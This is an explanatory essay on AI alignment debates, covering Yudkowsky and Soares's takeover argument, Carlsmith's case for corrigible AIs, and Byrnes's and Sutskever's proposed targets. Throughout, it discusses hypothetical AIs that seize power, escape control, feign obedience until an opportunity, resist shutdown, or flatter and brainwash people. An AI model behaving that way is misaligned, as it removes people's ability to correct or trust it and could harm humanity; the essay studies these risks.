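Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay from that November, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith restates their central argument roughly like this:

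Premise 1: Current methods produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward in training.

Premise 2: The world that such an AI wants most is worthless by human standards.

Premise 3: A superintelligent AI could take over the world and get what it wants most.

Conclusion: If people build superintelligence with current methods, it will take over and create a world that is worthless by human standards.

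Carlsmith sees this as a version of an older argument, in which the AI's values need only be slightly wrong. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the book's website, gives the example of a superintelligence that has every human value except a taste for novelty, so it finds the best possible day and repeats it forever. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect this to happen, because they think real AIs' values will differ from ours by much more. But the example matters for an AI with copied human drives, whose values might differ only a little.

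A simple model shows why power makes a small error worse. Suppose the world has 100 units of resources, half devoted to comfort and half to novelty, and people value the result at √(comfort × novelty). An AI that cares only about comfort moves as many units as it can from novelty to comfort, and the more it can move, the less people value the result.

| Units the AI can move | Comfort | Novelty | Value to people |
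|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 60 | 40 | 49 |
| 40 | 90 | 10 | 30 |
| 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The AI's values are equally wrong in every row, but they do hardly any harm until it controls a large part of the world.

The complete loss of value in the last row depends on the AI not caring about novelty at all. If it instead maximised comfort^0.9 × novelty^0.1, it would stop at 90 comfort and 10 novelty even with unlimited power, and people would keep a value of 30. The loss also depends on the formula for what people value. If they cared only about the sum of comfort and novelty, the AI would do no harm. Carlsmith complains that nobody has rigorously worked out when small differences in values should have such extreme effects.

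Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI caring about us a little would be enough to save us. They point out that even people who love nature might edit out mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might edit us too. An AI that cared slightly about "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. Or it might let people change over the centuries but nudge them towards whatever it preferred.

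Robin Hanson objects in his review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, that this reasoning would also condemn our own descendants, since culture changes what people want. A commenter replies that most ways of putting iron together don't make an engine, yet a good engineer can improve an engine's design. On this view, values can survive changes made by people who understand and care about those values, but not random changes. An AI's strange upbringing could be either kind of change, depending on how well its developers understood the effects.

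### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith accepts that an AI with slightly wrong but otherwise human values would ruin the future if it had great power and was free to pursue them. But he doesn't think developers should build an AI like that. He uses two of Yudkowsky's terms. A *sovereign* AI has such good values that people could safely let it shape the entire future without being able to stop it. A *corrigible* AI has imperfect values but follows instructions and lets people correct it or switch it off. Carlsmith wants AIs that don't take over the world at all, and he points out that even a sovereign with perfect values would probably take over, because that would help it do good.

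Such an AI would be safe mainly because it refused to do certain things, not because it wanted the right future. Carlsmith compares this to a person who won't lie today, even if refusing means she will tell five lies later. An AI with this attitude would obey an order to shut down, even though it could follow many more instructions by staying on.

Carlsmith thinks motives of this kind can be somewhat wrong without causing a disaster. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. Two people, Bob and Sally, may also disagree about what counts as honest in bizarre cases, yet both be trustworthy in ordinary life and probably in many unusual situations. Similarly, a program with a slightly odd concept of a cat can recognise most cats in unfamiliar photographs. Asking it for the most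 catlike image possible is riskier, because that pushes the odd concept to its extreme. He thinks rejecting attempts to seize power is more like recognising a cat.

Carlsmith calls motives human-like if they use human concepts. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would qualify if its concept of a paperclip matched ours. His argument therefore suggests that an AI could be safe without compassion or pride. A commenter on the essay doubts this, because people's principles often depend on their self-image. An AI trained mainly to get results might lack such a self-image and treat its principles as obstacles. If the commenter is right, something like Approval Reward could be useful even in an AI whose main job is to follow instructions.

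Carlsmith agrees that obstacles are a problem, because an AI that wants to make money but refuses to lie might find a way to take over without lying. Giving the rule against lying more weight doesn't fully solve this, and an AI that gave it infinite weight might become obsessed with avoiding the slightest risk of a lie. He therefore also wants to limit what the AI can do, so that its motives need to rule out fewer routes to power.

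### What the reply assumes about generalisation

Carlsmith's plan has four steps:

1. The AI follows instructions in situations where it couldn't successfully seize power, and developers can tell whether it does.
2. It isn't just pretending to be obedient until it gets a better opportunity.
3. Developers study how its behaviour generalises until they have good reason to expect it to follow instructions when it could seize power.
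4. The instructions it gets in those situations rule out seizing power.

Strange motives mainly threaten the middle two steps. An AI with such motives will behave strangely in some situations, but Carlsmith argues that it may not encounter those situations, and that strange behaviour needn't involve a grab for power. He points out that chatbots already generalise fairly well, though they are weak evidence about a brain-like AGI. The CoinRun agents, which ran past the coin to a wall, are less reassuring. They did no harm, but nothing dangerous was possible in the game.

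Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI to constantly face unfamiliar situations, because it would have many more options. Carlsmith hopes developers could avoid some of this by making an AI more intelligent only while it has no chance to seize power, then testing it thoroughly before giving it more freedom. This would be harder with a brain-like AGI, because after a year of learning in the world it might differ a lot from the system its developers tested.

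Carlsmith is most hopeful about AIs with alien motives when they have intermediate ability and could help researchers find better methods. He doesn't claim that alien motives are safe in general, and he says we should be trying "extremely hard not to bet on" superintelligences with strange drives.

### Would one person's values satisfy another?

If a small error in a sovereign AI's values would be fatal, differences between people's values should be worrying too. Carlsmith raised this problem in an earlier essay, *An even deeper atheism*. Yudkowsky thinks a future would be worthless if it consisted of one perfect experience repeated forever, or of people living in machines that simulate a good life. But some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with such futures. If they still felt that way after careful thought, by Yudkowsky's standard they would be little better than an AI that wanted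 paperclips.

People with very similar values can also want opposite things in extreme cases. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both would fund a children's hospital. With unlimited power, however, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with happiness, while negative utilitarians might end all life to prevent suffering. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track across the city and then run to opposite ends of the region.

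Carlsmith says nobody has adequately defended the convenient hypothesis that everyone would agree after enough reflection, though many people hope it is true. He still thinks plenty of people would create a far better world than a paperclip-making AI would, so he doesn't conclude that we should each trust only ourselves. But his argument means that an AI with entirely human values could still be a bad choice to rule the universe.

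### Comparing the targets

Researchers have proposed several kinds of AI to aim for, and each can tolerate different mistakes.

| Target | How far its values could safely differ from ours | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful copy of human drives | Quite far if others can restrain it, hardly at all if it rules | It is spiteful or seeks status |
| Edited copy that acts on its own judgement | Very little | It takes over with a mistaken idea of what is good |
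| Truth-seeking adviser | Somewhat, if people can judge its advice | It misleads people, or they ignore it |
| Care for all sentient life | Very little about which beings count, and how much | Humans become a tiny minority of those it cares about |
| Obedience without human-like values | Quite far, if it reliably follows instructions | It flatters people, finds loopholes or obeys someone malicious |

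Steven Byrnes would edit the human drives before copying them into an AI, but the AI could still be dangerous if it cared about the future and acted on its own judgement. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he predicts that such an AI would escape human control and make itself ruler of the world to stop anyone from building a worse AI. He hopes it would be kind and eventually give up power. It would need what he calls a "spot-on notion of goodness" because it could build whatever future it wanted.

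Byrnes prefers the truth-seeking adviser. He imagines that one group has built a brain-like AGI and that others will do so within a year or two, perhaps months. The adviser could read every book and website but couldn't change anything in the world directly. It would work out how to protect people from a dangerous superintelligence, then explain their options. It would need to enjoy discovering the truth and sharing it, even with people who didn't want to hear it.

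People could reject an AI adviser's recommendations, which makes some mistakes in its values less serious. But an adviser that had never valued privacy might recommend a plan that would abolish privacy, and see no reason to mention this. Byrnes hopes that human-like social drives would help the adviser notice what people care about. If it cared too little about the future, it might give poor advice, and if it cared too much, it might escape and act on its own. People might also disbelieve a correct warning, and an adviser persuasive enough to overcome their doubts could also convince them of something false. Byrnes calls this his favourite plan because the others seem even worse, but he says he hates it and expects it to fail.

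Ilya Sutskever favours an AI that cares about all sentient life, but he admitted on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people might not like what a very powerful system did if it single-mindedly pursued even a sensible goal. He would like some limit on the power of the strongest systems, but doesn't know how to impose one. A small difference in how such an AI weighed different beings could matter enormously. If it cared equally about 8 billion people and a trillion sentient AIs, humans would make up about 0.8% of its concern. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an AI that values all life forms almost equally and builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals.

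Byrnes thinks an obedient AI would be harder to make than a good adviser. An AI that wanted people's immediate approval would flatter them, and one that wanted their eventual approval might brainwash them. An AI that took pride in being helpful might still be too polite to keep pressing an unwelcome truth. Carlsmith's version avoids some of these problems by having the AI follow instructions without trying to win approval. Even if it worked perfectly, people might gradually stop taking part in their own affairs. Sutskever imagines everyone replying "Great, keep it up" to short reports from an AI that earns their money and represents them in politics.

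### Whose values are human values?

If an AI is obedient, there is still the question of whom it should obey. Carlsmith says that people worried about extinction find this question frustrating, as if monkeys were fighting over a poisoned banana. He agrees that it won't matter who was in charge if everyone dies. But if developers solve the technical problem, they will have to decide whom the AI obeys.

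"Human values" could mean the drives that nearly everyone is born with, but people with those drives have become both rescuers and murderers. It could also mean the values people hold now, but these differ greatly between countries and often conflict within a single family. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and those close to them. If Bob wants the best for Bob and Sally wants the best for Sally, an AI can't fully adopt both their values.

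Yudkowsky has proposed a third meaning, which is what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more like the people they wished to be. This would leave room for moral progress, whereas an AI that permanently enforced the values of the 2020s would not. But people might still disagree after all that thought, and somebody would have to decide what counts as thinking well.

An AI built to Byrnes's design would learn its values partly from the people its developers chose for it to admire. Some candidates might let the police read every private message to catch child abusers, while others might not let the police read any. The AI could leave the decision to a vote, but it would then need to know whether children, foreigners and other AIs could vote, and people disagree about that too.
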